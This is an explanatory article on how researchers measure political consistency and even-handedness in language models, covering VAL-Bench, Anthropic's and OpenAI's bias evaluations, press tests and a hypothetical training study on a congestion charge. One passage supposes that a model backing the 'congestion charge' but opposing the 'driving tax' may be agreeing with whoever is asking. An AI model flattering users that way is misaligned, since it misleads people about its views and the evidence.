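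An average of 50 percent can also hide differences between training runs. Suppose she trains the mixed arm with ten random seeds, and five of the models always support the charge while the other five always oppose it. Each model is consistent, but their pooled answers average 50 percent, just as they would if every model supported the charge half the time. She should calculate consistency for each model before averaging.

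Outside researchers studying a finished commercial model can usually run only the checks on order, refusals and cues, because they have no copy of the model trained without the hostile texts and can't change the mixing ratio. If a chatbot contradicts itself about road pricing, they may find the wording that triggers the contradiction, but they can't show that disagreement in the training data caused it.

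### Whether models should be consistent

Gupta and colleagues built VAL-Bench on the view that a well-aligned model should express similar underlying views however a user frames an issue. They argue that contradictory value judgements can undermine trust and that users may adopt them. Their score does not depend on which side a model takes, and neutral answers count as consistent. They acknowledge that a model could therefore score well while holding values many people find undesirable.

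Gupta and colleagues attribute the base model's low score to next-token training, which reproduces the broad range of views in the data. They suggest that disagreement in the training texts could instead determine how firmly a model holds a view, as in theories of belief revision, where a thinker holds some beliefs more firmly than others and gives up the weaker ones first. Under this proposal, 700 favourable articles and 300 hostile ones would produce a model that always supports the charge, but less firmly than if all 1,000 had been favourable. They say no one can yet implement this directly, because researchers lack a way to measure contradiction and logical consequence inside a neural network.

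Jared Moore's 2024 work on value-laden questions found large models fairly consistent overall, but he doubts that consistency should be the goal. "Often, we don't want perfect consistency," he says in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), adding that models should represent a distribution of ideas. He also asks who should decide which values a model holds. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same answer about abortion could influence public opinion.

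Moore also argues that inconsistency counts against calling a model biased, since a biased person would act similarly in a variety of circumstances. This seems too generous to some models. A model that supports the charge in 80 percent of its answers is inconsistent but still leans heavily to one side. One that supports the "congestion charge" but opposes the "driving tax" may be agreeing with whoever is asking.

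The two views are partly compatible, because a model can represent a range of positions within a single answer. A model that describes the main arguments on both sides every time offers the range Moore wants and gets full marks on VAL-Bench. A model that picks a side at random would score only about 50. The disagreement is mainly about models that commit to one side in each answer.

Which view is more convincing depends on what the user asks:

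- **A factual question:** "Did traffic fall in the first year of the neighbouring city's charge?" Here consistency is clearly better, though it doesn't make the answer correct. If the evidence is uncertain, the model should say each time that traffic probably fell. Saying "yes" in seven conversations and "no" in three would mislead most users about how certain the evidence is. Moore's argument concerns controversial questions of value, so he need not disagree.
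- **A value question:** "Should the city introduce the charge?" A user who gets "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday can't rely on either answer, which supports Gupta and colleagues. But a consistent "yes" gives every user the same side of an open dispute, which supports Moore. Describing both sides avoids both problems, at the cost of being less help to someone who wants a recommendation.
- **A request to argue a side:** "Write a speech against the charge." Writing this speech for one user and the opposite speech for another is no contradiction, because neither speech claims to give the model's own view. VAL-Bench's prompts fall between this case and the value question, because they ask for an argument but present it as the model's own belief.

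### Even-handedness is a different property

A model is even-handed if it treats opposing political requests equally well. AI companies usually report even-handedness when they test for political bias, and it is easy to confuse with consistency.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, such as asking for a persuasive essay on each side. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Separate scores record how often the tested model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

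The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Small differences mean little, because Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that asked them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. When GPT-5 was the judge, it agreed with the original judge 92 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most on Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the prompt had asked.

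Even-handedness scores can rank models differently from consistency scores. GPT-5 scored lower than Llama 4 Maverick on VAL-Bench, which measures consistency (26 to 33), but 23 points higher on Anthropic's even-handedness test. The two tests used different settings, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising, because a model that writes a strong essay for whichever side the user names does well on Anthropic's test and badly on VAL-Bench.

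OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes another approach. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
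- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models, and the models were least neutral on charged liberal questions. OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is a poor measure of bias in political conversations because it includes responses on all other subjects.

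OpenAI wants a model's reasoning and coverage to stay the same whatever the slant of the question, which is a form of consistency. But a model that answers "I support the congestion charge" to every wording would lose points each time for the third kind of bias on OpenAI's list, even though it is consistent.

Anthropic has continued to report results from its test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, says in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic reported 99 percent for its three Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site tried 36 pairs of its own on two of those models, and an outside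 judge model passed 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, 34 passes are compatible with a true rate between about 82 and 98 percent. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the company's 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores.

None of these scores measures how a model answers when someone asks for its view. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six models more than two dozen political questions, requesting 30-word answers, which journalists then labelled. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in the other 57 percent, while GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent. The word limit made balance harder but not impossible, since Gemini 3.1 Pro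 gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. A model can therefore write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one side in short answers.

Forced choices can produce an even stronger lean. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a test covering nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. Researchers at the design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. Grok's Republican share fell to 65 percent (47 of 72) in heavily Democratic districts, and GPT's Democratic share fell to 85 percent (57 of 67) in heavily Republican ones. The models also searched the web and found different sources, which may partly explain their choices. OpenAI says the test, which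 used its developer interface, doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Even-handedness and consistency can occur in any combination. Suppose four models each answer a neutral question about the congestion charge 100 times and then write one speech for it and one against it:

| | Both speeches are equally good | The hostile speech is much weaker |
|---|---|---|
| "For" 100 times | Consistent and even-handed | Consistent but not even-handed |
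| "For" 50 times, "against" 50 times | Even-handed but inconsistent | Neither |

To study how training affects even-handedness, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) compares models trained on articles correctly labeled by editorial perspective, models trained on the same articles with shuffled labels, and models trained ordinarily, without labels. The hypothesis is that the label "UNBIASED" will produce more even-handed answers from the models trained with correct labels, even if those models draw on articles written from several perspectives.

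Speeches can also reveal what a model learned from the minority side. Suppose the mixed arm, trained on 700 favourable and 300 hostile articles, answers "for" every time, so the hostile articles seem to have had no effect. The researcher then asks both this arm and a one-sided arm, trained on only the 700 favourable articles, for a speech against the charge. If the mixed arm's speech describes a nurse who pays £160 a month to reach her night shifts, and the one-sided arm never produces that example, the mixed arm learned it from the hostile articles, even though its direct answers never oppose the charge.
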